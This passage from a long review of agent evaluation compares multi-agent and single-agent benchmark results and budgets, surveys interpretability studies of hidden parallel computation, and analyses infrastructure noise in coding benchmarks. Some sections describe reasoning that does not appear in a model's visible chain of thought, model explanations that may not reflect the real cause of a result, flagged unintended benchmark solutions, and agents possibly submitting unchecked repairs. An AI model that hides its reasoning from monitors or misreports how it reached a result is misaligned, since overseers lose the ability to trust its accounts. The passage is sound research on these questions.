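| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
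| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8% gain on Finance Agent is a rise of 28 percentage points, from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all six benchmarks, the teams' average change was −0.3%.

The independent team did worst on five of the six benchmarks. Its aggregator neither compared the outputs nor held a vote, so the team had no way to choose among them. Its low scores therefore aren't evidence against repeated attempts.

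The average loss on SWE-bench Verified was small, but the effect also varied widely between models. GPT-5 nano rose from 5% alone to 35% in a centralized team, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% alone to 30% in an independent team. Each score comes from only 20 tasks and is typically uncertain by about 20 points either way. The averages for the two coding benchmarks cover nine models, although the paper's text says eight. Leaving out the extra model, Gemini 3 Flash, doesn't change the direction of the results in the table.

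Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. They estimated these factors from the tokens in the agents' records to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The 17.2 figure is easy to misread as an increase in the failure rate, which rose from 53.4% for single agents to 63.0% for independent teams, a factor of about 1.2.

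Checking by team members or an orchestrator reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average. But the overall success rates of teams that checked their work were still close to the single agent's 46.6%, at 47.7% for decentralized teams, 46.3% for centralized and 45.2% for hybrid.

### Did the teams have equal budgets?

If a team has more computation than a single agent, its gain may come entirely from the extra computation. Kim and colleagues say they matched both the maximum number of iterations and the total reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial. Their own settings and measurements are hard to reconcile with this claim.

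A single agent could take at most 10 iterations. A decentralized team had three agents, three rounds and three iterations per round, which makes 27. A centralized team's subagents could take up to 45, not counting the orchestrator. The measured usage differs in the same direction:

| | Single | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
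| Successes per 1,000 tokens | 67.7 | 42.4 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 13.6 |
| Implied tokens, single agent = 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

The last row is each success rate divided by the successes per 1,000 tokens. Single agents and centralized teams succeeded about equally often, so with equal tokens they would have had about equal successes per 1,000 tokens, but the centralized teams had less than a third as many. Perhaps the 4,800 figure includes only reasoning tokens, while the efficiency figure includes all tokens. Both could then be correct, but the total computation would still be unequal.

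Kim and colleagues didn't match time or money either. Three agents can work at once, so 27.7 turns need not take almost four times as long as 7.2. Each additional percentage point of success from a hybrid team cost about $0.008 with OpenAI's models and $0.024 with Anthropic's.

The unequal budgets cast more doubt on the gains than on the losses. The teams probably did worse on PlanCraft despite having more computation. On Finance Agent, extra computation could explain part of the improvement, but we cannot tell from the study how much.

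### A shared budget for a customer-service team

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users*, enforced a limit while the agents worked. They used the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, with another model playing the customer. The agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that ran the tools and an advisor on company policy, all using the same model. The study covered six models and about 7,950 conversations.

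All the team's agents drew on one allowance of completion tokens, the tokens a model writes, including hidden reasoning and messages to other agents. Yang and Shi left out the tokens that the agents read. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would have charged the team mainly for repeated copies of the same prompts. To set the allowance, they first let the single agent work without a limit and recorded its completion tokens $C$ in each conversation. The team's limit was then

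$$B = 4 \times Q_{0.75}(C)$$

where $Q_{0.75}(C)$ is the amount that three quarters of the single agent's conversations did not exceed. The team could therefore spend far more than a single agent normally did.

The team still did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. The weighted average loss over the 12 combinations in the main analysis was 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). About three quarters of the loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. The team's dollar cost was 1.4 to 3.1 times the single agent's.

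Yang and Shi then removed the limit for the three combinations where the single agent was weakest. At best, the team roughly tied the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens at the median to do so.

A comparison with Yang and Shi's second single agent helps explain the loss. This agent followed the team's routine of planning and reviewing, under the same limit, but in one context window.

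| Model and domain | Ordinary single agent | Single agent that plans and reviews | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telephone company | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, telephone company | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

In the two telephone-company cases, the team did significantly worse than the agent that planned and reviewed alone. Dividing the work may have caused this, but the single agent could also see the definitions of the database tools, which the team's orchestrator could not. When the orchestrator ordered a change to the data, the database agent carried it out exactly as issued only 25% of the time, although the study's registered plan required 90%. A correction raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with it. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against this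 particular team than against teams in general. The agents also took turns, so the experiment tests dividing the work but not doing it simultaneously.

### The 45% rule

Yang and Shi tested a rule proposed by Kim and colleagues that teams help when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and hurt when it does better. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would gain or lose in 15 of 16 combinations on the two coding benchmarks. In the customer-service study, the single agent was clearly below 45% in only two combinations, and the team scored lower than the single agent in both, by 13 and 22 points.

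There was already reason to treat the threshold with caution. It comes from the ratio of two estimated coefficients, 0.040 and 0.236. The first isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and the second is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for all the data coming from six benchmarks.

Yang and Shi also describe an artefact that can make such a rule appear from nothing. If a single agent happens to be lucky on a set of tasks, its baseline goes up and the team's apparent gain goes down. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real ability, and $\delta$ the true slope between ability and gain. A regression of gains on those baselines then finds

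$$\lambda\delta - (1-\lambda)$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and no true relationship, the slope is −0.2. Kim and colleagues compared teams with baselines from the same tasks, so this effect may explain part of their rule. Yang and Shi avoided it by measuring each model's ability on the other two domains. They estimated a slope of −0.41, but the confidence interval ran from −1.51 to +0.68, so the true slope could be negative or positive.

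Newer models complicate the rule further. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, and the best team beat the single agent with all three, by 6.7% to 41.2%. Their statistical model, which had picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, predicted that the hybrid team would be best with all three, but it was not the best with any of them.

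### Equal thinking tokens

Another way to match computation is to fix the number of thinking tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Tran and Kiela (2026) did this for questions that require several linked steps. The single agent could spend the whole budget on one line of reasoning, while the teams had to split it. Yang and Shi report that the single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest.

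Tran and Kiela also argue that a single agent that makes perfect use of its context is at least as information-efficient as any team, because a message between agents can lose information about the task but can't add any that the sender didn't have. Perfect use is a strong assumption, though, and a model that loses track of a long context might still benefit from splitting it among several agents. Systems that use the same number of thinking tokens can still differ in reading, tool use, time and cost.

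The best comparison for a complicated team may be simple repeated attempts by one model. Yang and Shi cite Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), who found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than one model that answered five times and submitted its most common answer, even though the teams cost up to ten times as much.

Liu and colleagues derive a condition for when a team should win on an equal budget. Suppose that several agents estimate a number and the team averages their estimates in stages. If each of $N$ agents has an amount of computation $x$, the squared error is approximately proportional to

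$$x^{-\beta}N^{-t}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how quickly one agent improves with more computation, and $t$ how quickly the team improves with more agents. Ignoring the computation used for messages, doubling the number of agents takes as much extra computation as doubling the computation of each agent. Doubling the number of agents divides the error by $2^t$, while doubling each agent's computation divides it by $2^\beta$, so adding agents reduces the error more only if $t > \beta$.

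Shared errors reduce $t$. If agents combine their estimates in groups of $g$, then

$$t = -\frac{\log\left(\rho + (1-\rho)/g\right)}{\log g}$$

Independent agents have $t = 1$, while groups of three with $\rho = 0.5$ have $t$ of about 0.37. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the independent agents are worth adding but the correlated ones aren't. For yes-or-no questions that agents settle by majority vote, Liu and colleagues derive a condition of the same form, $s > \beta$, where $s$ plays the role of $t$. Their simulations confirmed the predictions but share the theory's assumptions, so they are a weak test. The theory covers averages and votes, so it doesn't directly apply to a coding agent that tests five repairs and keeps the one that works.

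### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

Developers also publish single-agent and multi-agent scores side by side. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of web-search problems, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 83.73% for the best single-agent configuration and 86.57% for the multi-agent one. Anthropic revised these scores in March 2026, from 83.97% and 86.81%, after improved detection software flagged some solutions as unintended.

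Anthropic corrected the two conditions differently. In the single-agent condition, the software flagged three more solutions, and Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the problems. In the multi-agent condition, it flagged 11, and Anthropic reran those problems and found that 8 were still correct. Each condition therefore lost three correct answers, or 0.24 percentage points, and the gap stayed at 2.84 points.

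Each problem is worth about 0.08 points, so the effect of the different rules can be estimated. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent solutions wrong, the multi-agent score would have been about 85.9% and the gap about 2.2 points. If it had rerun the three single-agent problems instead, the gap would have been between 2.6 and 2.84 points. The multi-agent configuration stays ahead in both cases, but the choice of rule could account for more than half a point of its lead. Even if the same rule were applied to both configurations, the two percentages alone wouldn't show whether the lead came from parallel work or additional computation.

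### Separating parallelism from extra computation

Five independent attempts have the same chance of success whether they run in parallel or one after another. Without a time limit, the rise from 0.2 to 0.67 therefore comes from the additional attempts, and running them in parallel only saves time. But if each attempt takes fifty minutes and the limit is one hour, an agent working sequentially finishes one attempt and scores 0.2, while five parallel workers can reach 0.67.

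To isolate the effect of parallelism, an evaluator would run the same attempts simultaneously and then in sequence, with the same selector, token allowance and deadline. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Yang and Shi did this. Yang and Shi's comparison of the team with the single agent that plans and reviews comes closest to isolating the effect of dividing the work, but the orchestrator also lacks tool definitions. Tran and Kiela use equal thinking budgets, which separates the effect of how agents organise their reasoning from the effect of how much reasoning they do. Comparing one attempt with the best of five mixes the effects of parallelism and extra computation. On the published figures, the gains on Finance Agent also mix these effects.

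An evaluator usually can't match both tokens and time, because a team working in parallel tends to finish sooner with the same number of tokens and to use more tokens in the same time. Which one to match depends on the claim. A customer who pays by the token needs a comparison at equal cost, while someone repairing a failed payment system may care only about which arrangement finds the fault within the hour.

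## Can parallel activity inside a single model be separated?

An evaluator can count subagents because the harness starts each one, but a single model has no comparable units to count. If the agent in the bug-fixing test weighs two possible causes at once and writes down only one, the evaluator doesn't see the other.

### Why containers and logs don't help

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. In DeepSeek V3, an open model, the list has about 7,000 entries and passes through about 60 layers before the model picks the next token. Many components in each layer work in parallel. The list can therefore hold an intermediate sum, a plan for the end of the sentence and the grammar of the next word at the same time, even though the model outputs only one token.

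A container separates two programs by giving each its own files and memory. Two computations in one network use the same weights and write to the same lists of numbers, so there is no boundary to enforce. A log doesn't help either, because it records tokens, which appear only after the computations have merged. Hidden state that a provider keeps between requests is easier to deal with, because the provider can switch it off.

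Researchers with access to a model's weights can read its internal numbers or change them, and the two methods support different conclusions.

| Claim | What the researcher does | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Decodes the internal numbers | The decoder recovers a value that the model never wrote |
| The answer depends on it | Replaces the value with another | The answer changes to match the new value |
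| It belongs to a distinct process | Disturbs each suspected process in turn | Each disturbance changes one result and leaves the other alone |

### Dots in place of reasoning

Models often do better when they write out their steps, known as a chain of thought. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, asked whether meaningless dots could do the same job. They trained a small model of 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a series of short digit strings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the model has to decide whether

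$$x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod{10}$$

for some three of them, digit by digit. With twelve strings and a row of dots before the answer, the model was right every time. Without the dots it managed 66%, which is close to chance, despite five times as many training steps.

The dots help because each one gives the model another position to compute in. The model can add the first and second strings at one dot and the first and third at another. In the next layer, it checks at each dot whether another string completes the sum, and at the answer position it then checks whether there was a match at any dot. All of this can happen in parallel, and the text shows only dots.

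The model was hard to train, though. It learned to use the dots only from examples in which the pair sums were written out in a form that separate dots could reproduce. When each written step in the training examples depended on the one before, eight of nine models failed to use the dots. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, did no better with the dots than without them.

Some later models answer more accurately when given filler tokens, without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite a test by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked facts from 18% to 34%. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models that had to answer immediately, with or without the numbers from 1 to 100 between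 question and answer. The numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic problems with five to seven operations from 45.8% to 57.0%, but GLM-5 showed no significant improvement.

A higher score doesn't by itself show that the model used the filler positions to work on the question. In one case, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading the question, and Qwen3-235B still benefited from them. That benefit can't have come from a hidden calculation about the question. They also speculate that a model might use the filler to explore several candidate answers at once, but say they have no direct evidence for this.

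### Several tasks in one prediction

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, looked for parallel work in the probabilities that a model assigns before it writes anything. They gave Llama-3 70B a shuffled list of solved additions, some with the answer in digits and others with the answer in English, French or Spanish. For the new problem 91 + 83, the model assigned probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22 to the four correct forms of the answer. It had done the sum and prepared the answer in several languages. But once a model has produced its first token, it tends to continue with a single task, which Xiong and colleagues call "generation collapse", so a reader of the finished answer would see only one language.

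They then looked for the numbers inside a model that determine which task it does. In Llama-3 8B, a mixed prompt produced a pattern between the patterns for the separate tasks. Inserting a weighted average of two patterns made the model divide its probability between both tasks, so the pattern influences the output. But this result is poor evidence for two distinct processes, because the tasks are blended in one pattern. The artificial blend also produced more irrelevant answers than a real mixed prompt, so the blend explains only part of the effect.

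A related dispute is whether models that reason in internal vectors instead of words hold several chains of reasoning at once. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) claims that a model trained this way does. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) compared three ways of building such models and found signs of this only in models trained from scratch. Models adapted from ordinary ones either lost the alternative chains or used a shortcut that didn't need them. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a model processes several solutions in parallel just because its architecture would allow it.

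### Two numbers in a row of dots

The best evidence for separable contents comes from Brauer and colleagues. They asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", with filler before the answer. Fifty dots of filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy only from 21.1% to 24.1%. On systems of equations, filler raised accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0%.

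To read the internal numbers, they used the logit lens, which treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last and checks which token the model would produce. The first atomic number appeared at early dots and the second at later ones. In correct runs, the sum appeared just before the answer. In wrong runs, both atomic numbers appeared but the sum did not, so the model had retrieved both numbers but failed to add them.

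An automated version of this reading, in which another model interprets the 50 strongest tokens, recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. The interpreting model did not read all of these values directly. When the researchers replaced the two atomic numbers in DeepSeek's list with random ones, it still named both correct values 39% of the time, presumably by working them out from element names left in the list.

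To test whether the answer depends on these values, Brauer and colleagues transplanted the stored state at the dots from one question into another, using 405 pairs of questions that differed only in the first fact. The transplant raised the answer to the source question from 88th to 18th among the model's possible next tokens. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of that shift, while transplanting the other 41 moved the answer only 12 places. Results were similar for the second number at its own positions.

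The model stores two values in different places, and each can be changed without the other. This partly supports the third claim in the table, but a stored value isn't a process, and the lookups that produced the two values may share most of their machinery. The questions were also chosen because they split neatly into two named facts, whereas the possible causes of a software bug may not correspond to any single word that a lens could detect.

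### Information that the model has but doesn't use

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a more refined lens and tried it on Claude models. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and a thousand texts. It estimates how a small change inside the model affects what the model will say, now or later, so the lens picks out words that the model is ready to use even if it never writes them.

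In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a crooked painting after being told to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The copied sentence contained no trace of the arithmetic. This is about as close as a lens reading can come to showing that a model is doing two tasks at once.

A second experiment tested whether a model uses the information it represents. Researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages. The word "Spanish" was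 readable at similar rates in all three tasks, so an evaluator could not have used its presence to determine which answers depended on it.

The continuation must rely on some other representation of the language, which suggests separate routes. But the swap changes the report without changing the continuation, which is only half of the evidence listed in the table. An intervention that changed the continuation without changing the report would strengthen the case for two processes.

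An empty reading from the lens also doesn't prove that nothing else was going on in the model. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their lens never captures more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal state.

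*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found a similar gap with a different method. Researchers could tell which of 14 tasks a model was doing from its activations at almost any point in the prompt, but only certain tokens yielded a representation that made the model do the task in a new prompt.

### Giving the model a second job

Most evaluators can't inspect the internals of the models they test, so they have to rely on behaviour. Baherwani and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 multiplication problems with a hidden rule that it should write "N/A" if the answer was odd. With filler, the model followed the rule in 44.5% of the cases where the rule applied, up from 33.5% without filler, and multiplied just as accurately on the other problems. Qwen3-235B's rate of following the rule rose from 0% to 98.8% with filler, but it multiplied much less accurately,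 so it seems to have given up one task for the other.

Whether a product is odd can be determined from the last digits of its factors, because it is odd exactly when both factors are. The rule is therefore easier than Baherwani and colleagues suggest when they say it requires the model to compute a property of an answer it hasn't produced yet. Opus showed no significant gain under two harder rules, based on remainders after division by 3 and 7. The experiment shows a model handling a second condition alongside its main task, but it doesn't show a complete second calculation running in the background.

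Other tests add an unrelated task and check whether performance on the main task drops. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), the model has to compute 34 × 26 silently, or remember three words, and report the result at the end. A longer prompt could lower the score by itself, so *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), in which a model counts while handling a second task, includes a control prompt of the same length with the second task's answer already printed. If the model counts less accurately with the second task than with the control, the two tasks probably rely on something they share. That would be evidence of interference inside the model, but it wouldn't show the evaluator how to remove it.

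Researchers can also ask the model what else it is thinking about. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed and named the concept correctly. Lindsey compared these trials with controls without an inserted pattern, and warned that some details of the model's descriptions may be embellishments. Gurnee and colleagues give a reason to keep such controls. When they had Sonnet 4.5 begin its reply by claiming to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", although they had not injected any thought.

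### Jacoby's two tests

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with people. *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation* points out that no memory test draws on a single process. Larry Jacoby therefore devised a way to estimate the contributions of two processes from a pair of tests. *Attention, memory and consciousness* describes one of his 1991 experiments, in which people read some words or solved them as anagrams, then heard a second list. In the inclusion test, they had to say "old" to any word from either list. In the exclusion test, they had to say "old" only to the words they had heard.

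Take a word from the first list. In the inclusion test, a person can get it right by recollecting where it came from, with probability $C$, or because it just feels familiar, with probability $A$. In the exclusion test, recollection prevents the mistake of calling it "old", so the mistake happens only when the word feels familiar and recollection fails. If the two are independent, the rates of "old" answers are

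$$I = C + A(1-C), \qquad E = A(1-C)$$

Subtracting gives $C = I - E$, and then $A = E/(1-C)$. With $I = 0.8$ and $E = 0.3$, controlled recollection is $C = 0.5$ and automatic familiarity is $A = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6$.

Curran and Hintzman objected in 1995 that the two aren't independent. Some words are more memorable than others, and people may both recollect them more often and find them more familiar. Suppose half the words have $C = 0.8$ and $A = 0.8$, and the other half $C = 0.2$ and $A = 0.4$. The true averages are again 0.5 and 0.6. But $E$ is now 0.24, so the method gives $A = 0.48$. In general, the estimate of $A$ is too low by

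$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{1-\bar{C}}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average of $C$. Jacoby and his colleagues replied that correlations of this sort are usually too small to do much damage. His main defence of independence was invariance: under some conditions one estimate changes while the other stays put, which would be odd if they were tied together. It is a reasonable argument, though an estimate can also stay put because two errors cancel.

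An evaluator could use this method to study how a hint in the task files affects a model. The evaluator would tell the model to give the hinted answer in one test and any other answer in the second. The resulting numbers may be unreliable because both contributions would pass through the same layers, and an easy question could strengthen both. The equations also require $A$ to be the same in both tests. Gurnee and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than saying nothing about it, so telling a model to avoid the hint might increase the hint's influence.

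The method also cannot show that there are two processes. *Asking the right questions* explains that the method assumes both contribute. Solving two equations for two unknowns will usually give a value for each, even if the model has only one process that responds differently to the two instructions.

### When it matters for a test

None of this necessarily undermines a claim about total performance. If one model passes 31 of 50 bug-fixing tasks without help, it made all the decisions, however many computations it ran in parallel. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, $D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$ can still hold.

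Claims about how the model found the bug are harder to support. The model may write that it followed an error message to the faulty function when it had in fact recognised the program from its training data. A passing test result is consistent with both accounts. Reading the model's internal state could show that it represented the program's name, and replacing that representation could show whether the repair depended on it. Without access to the weights, the evaluator can report what the model wrote, but cannot present it as the cause of the repair.

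A model can still work on a problem when its visible reasoning is turned off. Adding a count to 100 between the question and the answer raised Opus 4.5's score on the arithmetic problems by 11 points. Two laboratories could both report scores "without reasoning" from tests that differ only in what the prompt places there, so they should publish that text with their scores.

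## What happens when processes compete for computing resources?

Separate programs are easier to keep apart than computations inside one network, but programs on the same machine still share its hardware. Containers can give each of the forty bug-fixing runs its own files, but not more processors, memory or network capacity than the machines have. All forty runs may also send requests to the model's provider under one account.

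### From a busy machine to a failed task

The effect of competition depends on the resource. When processor time is short, the operating system makes programs take turns, so they all slow down. Downloads also slow down when many runs share one network connection. If a container exceeds its memory limit, however, the system kills it rather than slowing it down. A provider that allows a fixed number of requests per minute rejects the rest, and the harness then has to wait and retry or give up.

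If slow downloads and test runs push the fifty-minute repair past its one-hour limit, the grader records a failure, as it would for an agent that never found the bug.

Different tasks run short of different resources. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) raised the rate of incoming requests twelvefold. Processor time limited SWE-bench, which tests software repair, while disk access limited BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark that writes a lot of data. Memory use grew 5.8 times for web search but only 1.6 times for coding. The study replayed recorded model outputs, so the agents couldn't react to the delays. A live agent might give up on a slow test suite and submit an unchecked repair, which would look like carelessness.

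Runs can fail when agents compete for a limited number of requests. In a simulation described in *HiveMind* (2026), 72% to 100% of agents failed when ten or more sent requests without coordination. A scheduler that queued requests reduced the failure rate to between 0% and 18%, although the work took longer. The simulation used a mock server, and each agent stopped permanently at its first unrecoverable error, so the figures show how severe the problem can get but don't estimate how often it is that severe.

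### Anthropic's six resource settings

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how computing resources affect a benchmark score. Anthropic had noticed that its scores on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

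Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of processor capacity and memory for each task. Anthropic's cluster treated this amount as both a guaranteed minimum and a hard maximum, so a momentary spike in memory use could kill a container. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict enforcement of the specification (1×) to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

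| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1× to 3× | 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| From 3× to no limit | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |
| From 1× to no limit | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to about 3×, the extra resources mostly prevented spurious crashes. Preventing these crashes barely raised the score because, according to Anthropic, most runs that crashed at 1× would have failed anyway.

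Above 3×, the score rose faster than the errors fell. Even if every prevented crash had become a pass, that would account for only 1.6 of the almost 4 points. Anthropic attributes the rest to strategies that need a lot of resources, such as installing large software packages, starting demanding subprocesses and running memory-intensive tests. In one task, fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, some models first install the standard Python data-science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of their solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which takes far less memory.

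The change at 3× is probably less sharp than it sounds. With a p-value of 0.40, the experiment didn't detect a difference, but it didn't rule one out, and scores across the moderate settings still varied by just under 2 points. The effect also depends on the benchmark. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten samples of each and up to five times the baseline memory, scores rose steadily with memory, but only by 1.54 points in total. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because these tasks use fewer resources.

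Anthropic changed each container's limits without changing the number of containers sharing a machine, but that number also affects how much memory each container can use. Anthropic recommends giving each container a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The memory between those two levels isn't reserved, so a container can use it only when other containers leave it free. An agent might get three times the specification on a quiet machine and only the guaranteed amount on a crowded one. Anthropic therefore recommends choosing levels at which scores are about the same, so that this difference matters little.

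### More time on Terminal-Bench

Time limits can matter even more than memory. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. Where a task's limits were too tight, they generally raised them to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. That is enough for someone who already knows the answer, but an agent also has to explore. More than half of the failed trials on version 2.1 still ended in a timeout.

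A timeout doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded with more time, so Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits to 32 times the original. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's baseline harness. Most of that gap disappeared with the longer limits. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 was mainly slower, but the standard limits made it look less capable. Any delay caused by other runs would affect a slow harness first.

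Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues removed the memory and time limits of Terminal-Bench 2 together, and pass rates rose by roughly 5–10% across models (*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, 2026). Their experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from removing each limit.

For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench adopted the method from Anthropic's article, whose author ran the calibration experiments. They first ran the tasks with far more time, processor capacity and memory than necessary, then chose settings that didn't affect the final results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or responses that exceed the maximum output length. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still sometimes timed out. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion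 for Opus 5.

The maintainers also treat a change in resources as a change to the test. Such a change requires a new major version number and new runs, whereas a change to the grader only requires regrading the old runs.

A drawback of the generous limit is that an agent that needs seven hours for a repair now gets the same credit as one that needs twenty minutes. The maintainers also calibrated the limits using the agents they tested, so future agents that start many more subprocesses could hit them again.

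### How to score an interrupted run

Benchmarks differ in how they handle runs that fail because of the infrastructure. Gupta and colleagues count every such run as a failure, since leaving runs out can inflate the score. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of finding root causes in time-series data, restarts them. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests program optimization, excludes runs that an outside service interrupted but still scores those in which the agent itself used up the memory. *Gaia2* (2026) uses a simulated clock and pauses it while the model responds, so an outage or a rate limit doesn't use up the agent's time.

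The way killed runs are counted can change a score by more than the crashes themselves do. An agent that passes 50 easy tasks 90% of the time and 50 hard ones 30% of the time has an expected score of 60%. Hard tasks tend to need more memory, so an overloaded machine might kill 20 of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. The agent would then pass 54 tasks on average, which is 54% if the killed runs count as failures but 67.5% (54 out of 80) if they are excluded. Restarting the killed runs on a less busy machine would bring the expected score back to 60%, but it would also give a second chance to any agent that had caused its own crash.

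### A game of Werewolf under load

Harnesses can also hide a failed request by substituting a default action, known as a fallback. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* how fallbacks can look like a difference in skill. Their agents played Werewolf, in which three werewolves secretly choose a victim each night and the other six players try to identify the werewolves. One of the six is a witch, who can save the victim or poison a suspect.

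If the witch's request to the model fails, the harness may skip her turn, and the good side loses her power for that night. If one werewolf's request fails, the other two can still choose a victim. If each request fails independently with probability $f$, the witch loses her turn with probability $f$, but three living werewolves lose theirs only with probability $f^3$. At $f = 0.1$, these probabilities are 10% and 0.1%. If one model played the werewolves and another played the good side, the first would therefore win more often on a busy server, even though neither had played any differently. Real overload probably makes requests fail together, which would narrow the difference.

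Gao and colleagues therefore tested the effect of concurrency, the number of things running at once, by running one version of their agents at a concurrency of 4 and again at 32. No request to the model failed at either level, so the danger they describe did not occur.

The good side won 39% of 200 games at the lower level and 30% of 100 games at the higher one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 20 points, so it may well be due to chance. No requests failed, so unequal fallbacks can't explain the gap, but 100 games are too few to rule out some other effect of load. The gap is about half the size of the study's main result, in which the good side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39% when the agents received a running estimate of who the werewolves were. No requests failed on either side of that comparison, but a difference in load between them would have made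 the result much harder to interpret.

### Fair comparisons on a changing machine

People who measure the speed of ordinary programs have the same trouble with shared machines. A run can warm up the processor or fill a cache, which changes the conditions for the next run. Melis argues in *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) that no realistic amount of averaging reveals a program's true speed under these conditions. But we can still find out which of two programs is faster.

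Melis assumes that the observed time $t$ is the program's own time $\tau$ plus a disturbance $\varepsilon$ from the state of the machine:

$$t = \tau + \varepsilon$$

The difference between the average times of programs $f$ and $g$ is then

$$\bar{t}_f - \bar{t}_g = (\bar{\tau}_f - \bar{\tau}_g) + (\bar{\varepsilon}_f - \bar{\varepsilon}_g)$$

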